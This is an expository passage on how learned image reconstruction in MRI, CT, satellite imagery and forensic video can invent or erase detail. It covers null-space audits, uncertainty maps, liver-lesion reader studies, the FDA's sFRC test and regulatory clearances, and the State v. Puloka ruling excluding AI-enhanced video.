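One of the two procedures that Iagaru and colleagues propose does not use a reconstruction. A computer applies the forward model to every image in a collection and keeps those whose predicted data match the new measurement to within the noise. It then finds the two remaining images that differ most, for instance in a region that matters to the user. Half the distance between them is a lower limit on the worst-case error of any reconstruction method. A person can also look at the pair and decide whether the difference would matter.

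An experiment with handwritten digits shows how noise widens the feasible set. Iagaru and colleagues shrank images of 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained a network to restore them, separately at noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. They withheld all images of the digits 1, 3 and 4. The most similar shrunken images in the collection were 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so the added noise could make one look like another.

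The network trained without noise produced no hallucinations on the first 100 test images, even for digits withheld from training. At a noise level of 0.3 some false details appeared, and at 0.6 they were more frequent and worse. In one example, the network turned a 4 into a 9. Withholding digits from training cannot fully explain these errors, because the network trained without noise restored those digits well. The noise probably hid the evidence that distinguished a 4 from a 9, and the network filled in a digit it had learned.

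The calculated worst-case kernel size without noise was zero, because no two digits in the collection had exactly the same small version. But reducing 784 pixels to 144 leaves a null space of at least 640 dimensions, so two digits outside the collection might well share a small version.

For MRI, the search found no useful pairs. The researchers simulated eightfold acceleration on more than 16,500 brain slices from the fastMRI dataset. They did not know the right noise level, so they looked for the pairs with the most similar data. Even in the closest pairs, a network's reconstructions showed details that distinguished the two slices, so the data differed by more than noise. Whole brain slices apparently vary too much for a collection of this size to contain two with indistinguishable data.

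In the satellite test, a diffusion model (a generative network that builds an image by gradually removing noise) sharpened images from Sentinel-2, a European Earth-observation mission, from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. The researchers had only 179 pairs of images, so they cut them into more than 160,000 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels at high resolution and 4 by 4 at low resolution. Smaller pieces are easier to match, and many low-resolution patches fitted more than one high-resolution patch. In a random sample of 1,000, the model's errors reached the half-distance limit, which suggests that its outputs were near the middle of the feasible set and therefore lacked sharpness. Cutting up the images also discards their context. One alternative put farmland in the middle of a forest, which is unlikely but fits the reading.

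### Pasting in a suspected detail

The other procedure starts from a finished reconstruction and a specific doubt, such as whether a cyst is real or whether the method has missed one. It has four steps:

1. Check that the reconstruction fits the data and looks realistic.
2. Copy the alternative, such as a cyst or a patch of plain tissue, from another image and calculate how it differs from the reconstruction at that place.
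3. Project this difference onto the null space, which removes everything that the instrument would have recorded.
4. Add what is left to the reconstruction and blend the edges.

The altered image fits the data about as well as the original, apart from a small mismatch caused by the blending. If it looks realistic and shows the alternative, the data are not enough to tell which of the two is correct. If the projection has ruined the alternative, the instrument must have recorded part of it, and we can trust a consistent reconstruction on that point.

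Suppose a two-pixel reconstruction is (5, 5) and the suspected detail is an extra brightness of 4 in the first pixel, or (4, 0). The detail's null-space part is (2, −2), and adding it to the reconstruction gives (7, 3), which also sums to 10. Half of the extra brightness remains in the first pixel, so the answer depends on whether (7, 3) is a realistic object.

In brain scans, Iagaru and colleagues added blood vessels, removed others, replaced a ventricle (a fluid-filled space in the brain) and added a cyst. All four altered images looked realistic. The researchers calculated the data each image would have produced and gave them to a UNet, but none of the changes appeared in its output. If any of the altered images had been the true one, the network would have got that detail wrong. The projection did considerably change a mass, because much of it was captured in the readings, so no consistent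 method could have falsely produced that mass from those data.

Satellite images showed a similar contrast. An edit that changed some buildings from good condition to poor condition survived the projection, so no method can determine their condition from the low-resolution image alone. An attempt to remove a group of houses only blurred them, which is good evidence that the houses were there.

To compare the half-distance limit with actual errors, the researchers automatically swapped the ventricle in 2,000 brain scans and kept 1,686 pairs. The UNet's worst error on each pair was rarely as low as the limit but was of the same order of magnitude. The UNet's output usually matched neither version. The test does not measure how often a network overlooks such a change, because the researchers excluded pairs whose two reconstructions differed too much. They also simulated a single receiver coil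 at eightfold acceleration, which leaves more room for false detail than a typical hospital scan.

### What the audit takes for granted

The audit uses a set of realistic objects instead of the true image, and the choice of that set can determine the result. If each pixel can have any brightness from 0 to 10, the feasible set for a sum of 10 runs from (10, 0) to (0, 10), a diameter of 14.1. If someone decides that only values from 4 to 6 are realistic, the diameter falls to 2.8 for the same scanner, because the calculation now excludes bright spots. The guarantee against large hallucinations also requires the output to belong to the realistic set, and Iagaru and colleagues know of no general way to verify this.

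As a collection grows, the estimated diameter approaches the true one from below, provided the collection samples every kind of realistic object. Half the estimate is therefore a valid lower limit on the worst-case error. The full estimate is not an upper limit, because real collections are always incomplete, and some errors exceeded it in both the MRI and the satellite tests. A small estimate may only mean that the collection lacks a realistic object that fits the same measurement but looks very different, though a large estimate is still a valid warning. The problem is worst for rare diseases, since few collections contain many examples of them.

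The pasting test also requires a known, linear forward model and a person to think of the alternative and judge whether the result looks realistic. Even then, it shows only that the alternative is possible. A cyst that would fit the data might be present in one such patient in ten or one in ten thousand, and a doctor would need to know which.

### When many samples agree on the same error

A seemingly easier check is to have a generative model produce many reconstructions from the same data and map how much they vary at each pixel. This common measure of uncertainty can be too low. If a model produces 20 reconstructions that are all close to (9, 1), the map will show almost no uncertainty, even though (1, 9) fits the data just as well. *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Approximate Posterior Sampling for Sparse-View and Limited-Angle CT* (2026), which maps the variation among 20 reconstructions, warns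 that low variation may mean either that the answer is well determined or that the sampler has not explored enough.

If the feasible set is wide, close agreement among a method's outputs is a bad sign, because it is one of the conditions under which Iagaru and colleagues prove that the method must produce false detail for some object. In one of their MRI examples, they treated an altered scan as the truth and ran the UNet on eleven versions of the data with different noise. All the outputs were within 0.0000133 of the first one, on average per pixel in the region of interest, but at least 0.00125 from the truth, which is about 94 times as far.

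Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024), in *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, tested uncertainty estimates calculated from sampled images. They blurred small photographs, restored them with five methods and calculated for each restoration a region that should have contained the true image 95% of the time. The most accurate method, a diffusion model, had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 43.0 decibels, but over 2,500 repetitions its regions contained the true image 0.0% of the time. An older method scored only 31.7 decibels, but its regions always contained the true image because they were too wide. The diffusion model's accuracy therefore did not show whether its stated uncertainty was right. A miss does not necessarily mean that the model invented an object, since small errors spread over the whole image can also put the true image outside the region.

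The problem can be worse for unfamiliar objects. *Active Diffusion-Based Inference for Ill-Posed Inverse Problems under Incomplete Priors* (2026) reports that a diffusion model may give a narrow range of answers when the truth lies outside its training data. It proposes training several models separately and treating disagreement among them as a warning. This should help when the models extrapolate differently, but models trained on the same examples can also agree on a wrong answer.

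Variation among samples can also overstate uncertainty. In *Measured-Subspace Consistency*, Lee and Choi (2026) found that MRI reconstructions from some diffusion models differ even in values the scanner has measured. Only noise should cause differences there, so part of the apparent uncertainty comes from the sampler. Replacing those values with the scanner's readings reduced the differences by a median factor of 16.5 for one widely used sampler. This check needs no ground truth, but it leaves variation in the unmeasured part unchanged, so it cannot expose a false detail that all the samples share.

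Uncertainty maps do sometimes flag invented detail. *QUTCC* (2025) shows an accelerated MRI scan in which two methods invented the same feature, and both marked that area as highly uncertain. It is reasonable to look again at any area marked this way, but low uncertainty is weak evidence that the image is right.

*Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (Gätzner and Kirschner, 2026) obtains a firmer guarantee for X-ray scans by not requiring images to be realistic. It defines a region containing every image that would make the recorded X-ray counts sufficiently probable. The threshold depends on how well each successive reconstruction predicts the next X-ray view. If the physical model is correct, the region contains the true image with a chosen probability, such as 95%, whatever the reconstruction method. The software can flag any reconstruction outside the region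 as conflicting with the data. But two images that predict identical counts are either both inside the region or both outside it, so the software can't detect a false detail in the null space until an X-ray from another angle records the difference.

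## CT scans from reduced data

A CT scanner builds cross-sections of the body from X-ray measurements. A source circles the patient while detectors on the far side measure how much of the beam gets through at each angle. The logarithm of the loss along a ray gives the total attenuation of the tissue in its path, so each reading is a sum, as in the two-pixel scanner, and a computer has to recover the separate pixels from many such sums. X-rays slightly raise the risk of cancer, so hospitals would like to use fewer of them. They can weaken the beam, which makes every reading noisier, or take fewer views, which leaves gaps in the data.

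### Noise, gaps and three ways to deal with them

Suppose a slice has four pixels, with dense tissue of value 4 at top left and bottom right and 0 in the other two. Horizontal rays add up the rows and vertical rays add up the columns, so all four readings are 4. The readings would be the same if the dense tissue were at top right and bottom left instead. A ray along the diagonal from top left to bottom right would give 8 in the first case and 0 in the second, so leaving out that view enlarges the null space.

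A weaker beam instead makes each measurement less precise. X-rays arrive as separate photons, and a detector that should count 10,000 of them is typically off by about 100, or 1%. At a quarter of the dose it should count 2,500 and is typically off by 50, or 2%. Large organs remain visible, but a small lesion that differs only slightly from the tissue around it can disappear in the noise.

*Filtered backprojection*, long the dominant method, spreads each reading back along its ray and adds up the results from all angles. This alone would blur the image, so the computer first sharpens each view with a filter. The calculation is fast and uses no examples of anatomy, but the filter amplifies noise, and missing views leave streaks. *Iterative reconstruction* works like the older MRI methods, usually with a preference for smooth images as its prior. It reduces noise but can make tissue look blotchy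 or plastic. Learned methods replace that preference with a network, trained on high-dose and low-dose scans, that estimates how a noisy scan would have looked at a higher dose. Their images tend to look more natural, which makes it harder to notice when the data were poor.

### Cleaner livers with fewer lesions

In *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases*, Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022) studied 51 people whose colorectal cancer had spread to the liver. Each had two scans in the same breath hold, one at the standard dose and one with 65% less radiation. Three radiologists preferred the reduced-dose images, which a neural network had reconstructed, to the standard-dose images from filtered backprojection. Metastases also stood out more from the liver, relative to the noise, in the reduced-dose images. But the radiologists found only 47 of the 65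 lesions no larger than 5 mm at the reduced dose, compared with 63 at the standard dose.

Jensen and colleagues found a difference in detection only for these small lesions. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cite the study's totals as 159 of 161 lesions detected at standard dose and 136 at reduced dose. These totals imply that 7 of the 96 larger lesions were also missed at reduced dose. They note that the study changed the dose and the reconstruction method together, so it cannot show which one caused the drop in detection.

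For *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (2025), Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues scanned 44 patients at three doses during a single injection of contrast material. They reconstructed every scan twice, once with an iterative method and once with the strongest setting of TrueFidelity, a learned method from GE HealthCare. Two radiologists read the scans for lesions without knowing the dose or the method. A third used the standard-dose scans and all the patients' earlier and later imaging to establish which lesions were real. The table gives the lesions that at least one reader found, and the noise in the liver in Hounsfield units (HU), the CT scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000.

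| Dose and method | Noise (HU) | Over 10 mm | Over 5 and up to 10 mm | Up to 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, iterative | 11.2 | 104 of 115 | 142 of 169 | 43 of 64 |
| Standard, learned | 7.0 | 105 of 115 | 142 of 169 | 42 of 64 |
| Medium (54%), iterative | 13.5 | 92 of 115 | 98 of 169 | 32 of 64 |
| Medium (54%), learned | 8.1 | 99 of 115 | 99 of 169 | 29 of 64 |
| Low (36%), iterative | 15.4 | 99 of 115 | 81 of 169 | 21 of 64 |
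| Low (36%), learned | 8.8 | 100 of 115 | 89 of 169 | 16 of 64 |

At each dose, the two methods revealed about the same number of lesions overall, so the lower dose probably caused most of the loss. Readers found 59% of all lesions in the network's low-dose images, compared with 83% in the standard-dose iterative images. The network's low-dose images had less noise, however, so the usual warning sign was missing. Omissions increased, but the number of false alarms stayed between 15 and 25 at every setting, with no sign that the network was inventing lesions.

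The study may exaggerate the effect of dose, because the reference radiologist relied partly on the standard-dose scans, and the reduced-dose scans came slightly later, when the contrast material in the liver had begun to fade. But the pattern is what one would expect from a method that weighs its prior against noisy data. Such a method suppresses lesions along with noise. Under the formula from Tricard and colleagues, a method that keeps half of a lesion's difference from normal at full dose keeps only about 26% of it at 36% of the dose, because the noise variance is 2.8 times as large. TrueFidelity's workings are proprietary, so this is only a plausible account of what it does.

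Other studies are more favourable. In *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, one of two readers found significantly more lesions with TrueFidelity than with an iterative method, but both methods used the same scans, with no reduction in dose. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI-Powered Image Reconstruction Facilitate Lower Radiation Dosing* reports that a learned method might allow 45% less radiation when looking for liver metastases. That study also switched to dual-energy CT, which gathers different data by recording X-rays at two energies, so the network may not account for all of the reduction.

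Recent studies outside the liver also found that learned reconstruction improved image appearance more than detection. In *Deep learning reconstruction enhances image quality in contrast-enhanced CT venography* (2025), all three readers rated the learned images better overall, but their sensitivity to blood clots did not change significantly. *Performance of Deep Learning Reconstruction for Detection of Early Ischemic Changes* (2026) found that 67% of readings of early stroke damage were within one point of the reference score with the learned method, compared with 64% with an iterative method. In *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Qurashi (2026) concludes that very low doses or strong settings may suppress subtle findings or create structures that do not exist, and that evidence on diagnostic accuracy remains limited.

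### One loop of bowel becomes two

Reader studies take a lot of work, and each covers only the lesions its designers chose. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an automatic test for a wider range of errors. The four researchers, also at the FDA, reduced the resolution of abdominal CT images by a factor of four and had a network restore it. In one image, the network turned one continuous loop of bowel into two. Both looked like normal bowel, and the mistake became clear only when the researchers compared the output with the original.

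Their test, *scanning Fourier ring correlation* (sFRC), compares a restored image with a reference image one small patch at a time, so that correct anatomy elsewhere cannot mask a local error. It breaks each patch into spatial frequencies, the stripe patterns described earlier for MRI, and groups those of similar width into a ring. For each ring it calculates

FRC = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²),

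where F₁ and F₂ are the components of the two patches, the star marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over the ring. If the reference has components (3, 4) and the output has the same, the correlation is 1. If the output has (4, −3), it is 0. An output of (1.5, 2) also scores 1, so the test can overlook detail that has faded evenly, which is a weakness where faint lesions are concerned.

The correlation usually falls as the stripes get narrower. For each patch, sFRC finds the frequency at which the correlation drops below a fixed level, which Kc and colleagues set at 0.5 for CT. In a faithful patch, the correlation stays above that level until the detail is fine, but it tends to drop at a lower frequency if a structure is false or missing. To set a threshold frequency for flagging patches, people first mark some known hallucinations. If the drops in these occur at 0.28, 0.31 and 0.34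 cycles per millimetre, the threshold is set just above 0.34, and the software draws a red box around any later patch whose drop occurs at or below it.

For the CT task, Kc and colleagues marked three kinds of error in five images: plaque-like spots, indentations and distortions of small structures. This gave a threshold of 0.35, which they relaxed to 0.33 because 0.33 still caught all three kinds. At that frequency, the stripes repeat about every 3 mm. They tested two networks, SRGAN and SR-WGAN, on 188 images divided into 12,032 patches. Both had learned to generate detail that a second network could not distinguish from real detail. They tested each on smooth images like those in its training set and on sharper, unfamiliar ones. They also tried bicubic interpolation, a simple formula that fills in pixels from their neighbours.

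| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio, sharp images (dB) | Patches flagged, sharp | Patches flagged, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation | 32.86 | 39.0% | 36.8% |
| SRGAN | 33.72 | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| SR-WGAN | 36.05 | 7.5% | 4.2% |

SR-WGAN had the better quality score but more flagged patches, which Kc and colleagues think could reflect either more hallucinations or more false alarms. Both networks did worse on unfamiliar images, as expected. The test also found kinds of error that nobody had marked, including fat that SRGAN rendered as air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air in the wrong place, so that error could mislead them.

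The share of flagged patches, which Kc and colleagues call a "hallucination rate", is better understood as a rate of local mismatch. Bicubic interpolation has by far the highest rate, though its main fault is blur, which nobody would mistake for anatomy. In the MRI part of the study, the test flagged 60 of 196 patches when a plain inverse Fourier transform used a third of the data, and 43 when a UNet processed the result. Even after the UNet repaired some of the damage, the test flagged about twice as many patches as it did for the plain transform with half the data.

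sFRC's results also depend heavily on its settings. In a third task, an advanced method called PAIL rebuilt a CT image from only 36 views. sFRC flagged nothing at a threshold of 0.33, but it flagged several regions at a threshold of 0.50 with smaller patches. A medical officer confirmed errors in those regions, including abnormal-looking bowel and missing boundaries between muscles. A maker of reconstruction software could therefore avoid having errors flagged by choosing a lenient threshold.

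The evidence for sFRC is still limited. The CT test images all came from one patient, who also supplied the five images used to set the threshold, and the MRI results come from four scans. Medical staff found real errors in most of the flagged MRI patches, but nobody has counted all the false alarms and misses. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, which has included sFRC since September 2025, describes its MRI results as overlapping "fully" with Bhadra and colleagues' hallucination maps. However, Kc and colleagues found a large but incomplete overlap. Each method missed some errors that the other caught, and both missed some others.

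The sFRC test always needs a reference image of the same anatomy, usually from a full-dose or fully sampled scan. A manufacturer can collect pairs of reduced-data and reference images during development and use them to qualify a method before hospitals adopt it. A hospital cannot use sFRC to certify one patient's reduced-dose scan, because the reference would be the full-dose scan it chose not to do.

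### Disks in water and lesions added by computer

When no reference scan exists, researchers can scan a phantom and compare the image with its known design. The FDA offers software for a phantom it developed with an industry group, a cylinder that absorbs X-rays like water and contains four faint disks. The smallest disk is 3 mm wide and differs from its surroundings by 14 HU, and the largest is 10 mm wide and differs by 3 HU. A program called a *model observer* examines many images with and without each disk and calculates how reliably it can tell them apart. If a learned method does as well at half the dose as filtered backprojection at full dose, a manufacturer has some evidence for halving the dose.

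Success on the phantom may not carry over to patients. Filtered backprojection is linear, so its image of a disk in a liver is the image of the disk plus the image of the liver, and a disk in water shows how the method treats such disks anywhere. A neural network is nonlinear, so its treatment of a disk can depend on everything around it. A uniform cylinder is also easy for software that removes noise, because the correct output is flat almost everywhere.

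Phantom results have misled people before. When iterative methods came onto the market in 2009, studies reported noise reductions of about 75% in water phantoms, according to Szczykutowicz, Nett and colleagues in *Protocol Optimization Considerations for Implementing Deep Learning CT Reconstruction* (2021). But when radiologists then cut the dose sharply in routine abdominal scans, lesions became harder to detect. More realistic phantoms reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. In *Low-contrast detectability and potential for radiation dose reduction* (2022), Njølstad's group had 20 readers examine a liver-like phantom. Phantom studies of this kind showed better lesion detection at higher strengths of learned reconstruction, which is partly why the group chose the strongest setting for its patients. In those patients, learned reconstruction no longer had an advantage over iterative reconstruction.

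Researchers can also add a simulated lesion to a real scan, which gives them a known truth within real anatomy. Delfino and colleagues added one to a brain image from the fastMRI dataset. With fourfold acceleration, both a conventional method and a UNet preserved the lesion. With eightfold acceleration, both lost it, but the conventional image was obviously poor while the UNet's looked good enough for a diagnosis. The eightfold UNet image also had a lower average error than the fourfold conventional image, which still showed the lesion. This kind of test is good at revealing when a reconstruction omits the inserted lesion, but it is much less useful for finding a second loop of bowel, because nobody would know in advance to look for one.

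Xin He, an FDA scientist, and the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility asked the agency in 2025 to remove the disk test from its catalogue, arguing in part that the test was not structured to make hypotheses falsifiable. The FDA (2026) refused, replying that hypotheses have to be falsifiable while tools only gather evidence about them, and that scientists have used model observers for more than two decades. That is a fair answer about tools in general, but the claim that a method that does better on phantoms will reveal more lesions in patients is also a hypothesis, and the liver results count against it for at least one product. The FDA acknowledges that the disk test alone cannot support claims about particular patients or diseases.

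### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

Most imaging products reach the American market through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Delfino and colleagues explain that many of these products are approved for very general uses, such as producing images of the whole body. For these, manufacturers usually submit laboratory tests, overall assessments of image quality and sample clinical images. They generally do not have to show how well radiologists perform a particular task with the images, though they can submit such evidence to support a more specific claim. The FDA reasons that requiring a clinical study for every possible use would be too burdensome.

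That account includes no required test for hallucination. The FDA says developers may choose whether to use the tools in its catalogue, which include sFRC, and it has not evaluated the tools' suitability for any specific use. Reviewers can still question whether a manufacturer's evidence is adequate, but there appears to be no general rule that learned reconstruction software must pass a hallucination test.

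The evidence used to support clearances varies. Innolitics' *Deep Learning Image Reconstruction* reports that GE supported one clearance of the software behind TrueFidelity with bench testing and no clinical data. For SubtleHD-CT, which the FDA cleared in May 2026, Innolitics (2026) reports that radiologists rated 270 past cases for diagnostic usefulness and harmful artefacts. These ratings resemble the quality scores in Jensen and colleagues' study, which rose while small lesions went missing.

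In June 2026 the FDA cleared Enhanced Boundary for PCCT, GE software that sharpens the borders between brain tissues. GE's summary, which accompanies the clearance letter (FDA, 2026), reports that radiologists checked a range of difficult head scans for hallucinations and found none. The summary doesn't give the number of scans or indicate that the radiologists compared them with unenhanced versions. Without that comparison, they could have caught an implausible border but would probably have missed a false one that looked convincing.

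Manufacturers must also monitor reports of harm after a product goes on sale, but nobody can report a missing lesion until a later scan or a biopsy reveals it.

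## The AI-enhanced video in State v. Puloka

Before the FDA decides whether a reconstruction method may go on sale, manufacturers can test it on cases with known answers. A trial judge must rule on a single output, often when nobody can recover what the camera missed. In March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough of King County, Washington, had to decide whether the jury in a murder trial could watch a video that AI software had sharpened. *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as apparently an issue of first impression, one that courts had not decided before.

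### Ten seconds outside a sports bar

On 26 September 2021, Joshua Puloka shot and killed Ezra Taylor, Antoine Matthews and Angelia Hylton outside a sports bar in Des Moines, near Seattle. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, he argued that he had tried to calm a fight, fired at his opponent in self-defence and hit two bystanders by accident. A witness had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone and shared the video on Snapchat.

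The footage was blurry and low-resolution. Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer working for the defence, enhanced it with Topaz Video AI and then processed the result in Adobe Premiere Pro. Topaz is a commercial program that uses machine learning to enlarge and sharpen video. KING 5, a Seattle television station, reported that he had enhanced seven videos and that the defence planned to show at least this one. The original was already in evidence, so the dispute was about whether the jury could also see the enhanced version.

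### What the two experts told the judge

Racherbaeumer had worked with video since 1993 and acknowledged having no forensic training. He testified that the program had added sharpness, definition and smoother edges. He did not know what videos its developers had trained it on or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque and proprietary. He also could not say whether forensic analysts used the program, although it had been on sale for about three years, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington Court Rules against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence* (2024).

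The state called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst. According to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, Fredericks had testified about 300 times in ten years, roughly half of them for the defence. He said that the enhanced frames had about sixteen times as many pixels as the originals. The program had added and removed information, and had changed the shapes and colours of objects.

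Some of the lost information was about how the phone had compressed the video. To save space, phones store some frames whole and others mostly as changes from earlier or later frames. This leaves blocky patterns that can help an analyst work out which details in a frame are new and which the video player has carried over from a neighbouring frame. The program had smoothed these patterns away, and Fredericks said this made accepted forensic analysis of the enhanced version impossible.

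Prosecutors argued that the video offered only an "illusion of clarity", according to SiliconANGLE (2024), while Puloka's lawyers called the alleged changes "exaggerated and overblown".

### Film makers or forensic analysts

Washington courts apply the *Frye* test, from the 1923 federal appeals decision *Frye v. United States*, to new scientific methods. The party offering the evidence has to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. The judge therefore has to decide whose acceptance counts, but doesn't have to determine independently whether the method is sound.

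The defence argued, correctly, that people who produce video had accepted the tool. But McCullough ruled on 29 March 2024 that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had neither reviewed nor accepted the tool and could not reproduce its results. Fredericks had explained that analysts in his field care about the integrity of an image, while a production tool makes it smoother and more attractive. A film maker can be satisfied with a sharp image of a hand in the wrong position, so film makers' acceptance of the tool is poor evidence that it shows the hand where it really was.

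This choice largely decided the outcome. Fredericks relied on warnings from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members include federal, state and local law enforcement agencies. A defendant might reasonably ask why those agencies' views should determine what the defence can show. Researchers who study generative image restoration would have been another plausible community, but they would probably have been wary too. *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's article for defence lawyers, cites a 2024 proof by Regev Cohen and colleagues that perfectly realistic restorations carry at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem.

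A similar doubling occurs in the two-pixel example. If (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally likely, the blurred answer (5, 5) always has a squared error of 32, while picking one of the two at random gives an error of 0 or 128, which averages 64.

McCullough also excluded the video on grounds that did not depend on *Frye*. Washington's Evidence Rule 702 requires expert evidence to be reliable and helpful to the jury, and he found that this video was not. He also found it failed the relevance requirement of Rule 401 because it used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value, and McCullough expected the video to confuse jurors and lead to a "trial within a trial" about the software.

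Topaz Labs, which made the software, strongly advised against using its video AI for forensic or legal purposes in a March 2024 forum post quoted in Resch's *Digital Parallel Construction*. Its chief executive, Eric Yang, later told the documentary makers anlen and Cizek, in *AI Enhancement Isn’t Assistance—It’s Reconstruction*, that enhancement synthesises detail rather than finding it.

The trial went ahead with the original video. In early May 2024, a jury convicted Puloka of eight felonies, including murder, and on 21 June McCullough sentenced him to life without parole, according to KING 5's *Man who killed 3 people outside Des Moines sports bar sentenced* and Kent Reporter's *SeaTac man sentenced to life in 2021 Des Moines triple murder*. The verdict has no bearing on whether the enhanced version was accurate, because the jurors never saw it.

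### Sixteen pixels from one

The enhanced video had sixteen times as many pixels as the original, four times as many in each direction. Resch suggests that lawyers build a cross-examination on the sixteenfold increase, since the software created about fifteen pixels for every one the camera recorded. But the methods Fredericks approved would also create fifteen if an analyst enlarged the video by the same amount, so the number alone is not enough to tell good enhancement from bad.

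Those approved methods use *interpolation*, which calculates new pixels from nearby ones by a fixed formula. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have a brightness of 20 and 60. *Nearest neighbour* copies each one, so enlarging the row fourfold produces 20, 20, 20, 20, 60, 60, 60, 60. *Bilinear* interpolation adds evenly spaced values of 30, 40 and 50 between the two. *Bicubic* interpolation fits a curve through more pixels and can produce values outside the original range. In a row of 20, 60, 60, 60, a common version gives 62.5 halfway between the second and third pixels, which creates a faint halo that was not in the original image.

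| Operation | Where the new values come from | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness adjustment | the same pixel, rescaled | very bright or dark areas lose detail |
| Nearest neighbour | the closest pixel | blocky edges |
| Bilinear or bicubic interpolation | a weighted mix of nearby pixels | blur, faint halos |
| Frame averaging | the same place in several frames | moving objects smear |
| Learned upscaling | the recording and patterns learned from other images | realistic false detail |

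Frame averaging is unusual because it uses more measurements. If the camera and the scene are still, averaging sixteen frames cuts random noise to a quarter of its level in a single frame. But hardly anything relevant stays still in a ten-second video of a fight.

There is a good argument that interpolation and learned upscaling differ only in degree. Interpolation also relies on a prior. The bilinear formula assumes that brightness changes gradually, which is wrong at the edge of a phone or a gun. Even the "original" video is partly calculated, because the player rebuilds many of its frames from compressed data.

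But the bilinear prior contains nothing about guns or phones. If the camera recorded a dark smudge in someone's hand, the formula returns a larger dark smudge. A learned upscaler may return a recognisable object, and which object it returns can depend on its training data. Retraining it on different videos could change its picture of this fight, which cannot happen with a fixed formula. The two methods therefore get their detail from different kinds of sources. The harm still depends on how much the network fills in, and one that lightly reduces noise fills in much less than one that turns a dozen pixels into a face.

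Bicubic interpolation did poorly in the FDA researchers' CT test, so a fixed formula is not always closer to the truth. But its errors mostly look like blur, and a juror who sees blur knows that some of the detail is uncertain. CaseBriefsCo reports that Fredericks, citing SWGDE, described nearest neighbour as the most accurate choice for small objects, partly because it is less likely to mislead people about how much detail the original contains.

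Conventional processing also leaves a record that another analyst can follow. In one case file from the Ohio Attorney General, an analyst logged the crop coordinates, the new size and the interpolation method for the relevant marked images. With this log, the other side can repeat each step and check whether someone chose the most helpful of several results. But reproducibility is a weaker guarantee than the *Puloka* ruling might suggest, because a network with fixed settings can produce the same false gun every time.

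An analyst could easily add a data consistency check by shrinking the enhanced frames to their original size and comparing them with the recording. If Fredericks was right about the changed shapes and colours, the enhanced video would probably have failed. A better tool might pass and still invent detail, because some changes to the enhanced pixels disappear when the frame is shrunk. If shrinking simply averages each block of sixteen pixels, these changes form a null space of fifteen dimensions per block.

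### Would it have helped to show both versions?

The defence had a respectable case for letting the jury see the enhanced video. The original was available, so jurors could have watched the two side by side while Fredericks pointed out the differences. People can easily miss a quick movement in a short, blocky clip, even if the camera recorded it, and a smoother version might help them see it. A program that combines several frames may also recover some real detail that no single frame shows clearly. A defendant needs only to raise a reasonable doubt, which is arguably a reason to give the defence more latitude than the prosecution with uncertain evidence.

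Comparing the enhanced video with the original works well for large changes, such as a jacket that has turned a different colour. It fails where the original is too blurred to confirm or rule out what the enhanced version shows, which is where people most want enhancement. If jurors can find the movement in the original once they know where to look, an expert can show it to them there. CaseBriefsCo notes that another defence expert, Matt Nodel, could base his testimony on the source video. KIRO 7's *La Familia Sports Pub shooter sentenced to life in prison* reports that there was also surveillance footage of the fight, and a second camera provides an independent measurement.

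Even a tool that often gets details right may provide little evidence about a disputed detail. Suppose it draws a gun in 60 of 100 blurry clips of people holding guns and in 50 of 100 clips of people holding phones. A gun in the output then multiplies the odds that the person held a gun rather than a phone by only 1.2, however sharp it looks. Researchers could measure such rates by filming staged scenes with a good camera, degrading the footage to phone quality and counting the errors after enhancement. Resch knew of no public forensic study that had done this for consumer upscaling tools. Without such a study, a juror can't know whether a gun in the enhanced video multiplies the odds by 1.2 or by 50.

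Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*, another law firm's commentary, suggests that a court might rule differently if no usable original existed or if a witness could explain the software better. Better testimony, especially with measured error rates, would be a good reason to reconsider. A court with no usable original would be more tempted to admit an enhanced version, but that version would be no more accurate.

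Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, suggested to KING 5 that courts could compromise by treating such video as a visual aid, like an animation of how an accident might have happened. Jurors would then at least know that they were watching someone's account of the event. But a visual aid is still supposed to represent the evidence fairly, and photographic detail makes it easy to forget that the video is only an account. A Minnesota District Court (2019) order was stricter about 3D scans of a scene. It let prosecutors use the scanner's data for measurements and distances but excluded the fly-through videos that software had made from the scans.

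### A phone that looked like a gun

An image from Minneapolis shows the effect invented sharpness can have outside a courtroom. On 24 January 2026, federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. *Trump White House says the latest Minnesota shooting victim had a gun* (Fingerhut, 2026) reports that several bystander videos reviewed by the Associated Press show Pretti with only a phone in his hand. Agents discovered during the struggle that he was carrying a handgun.

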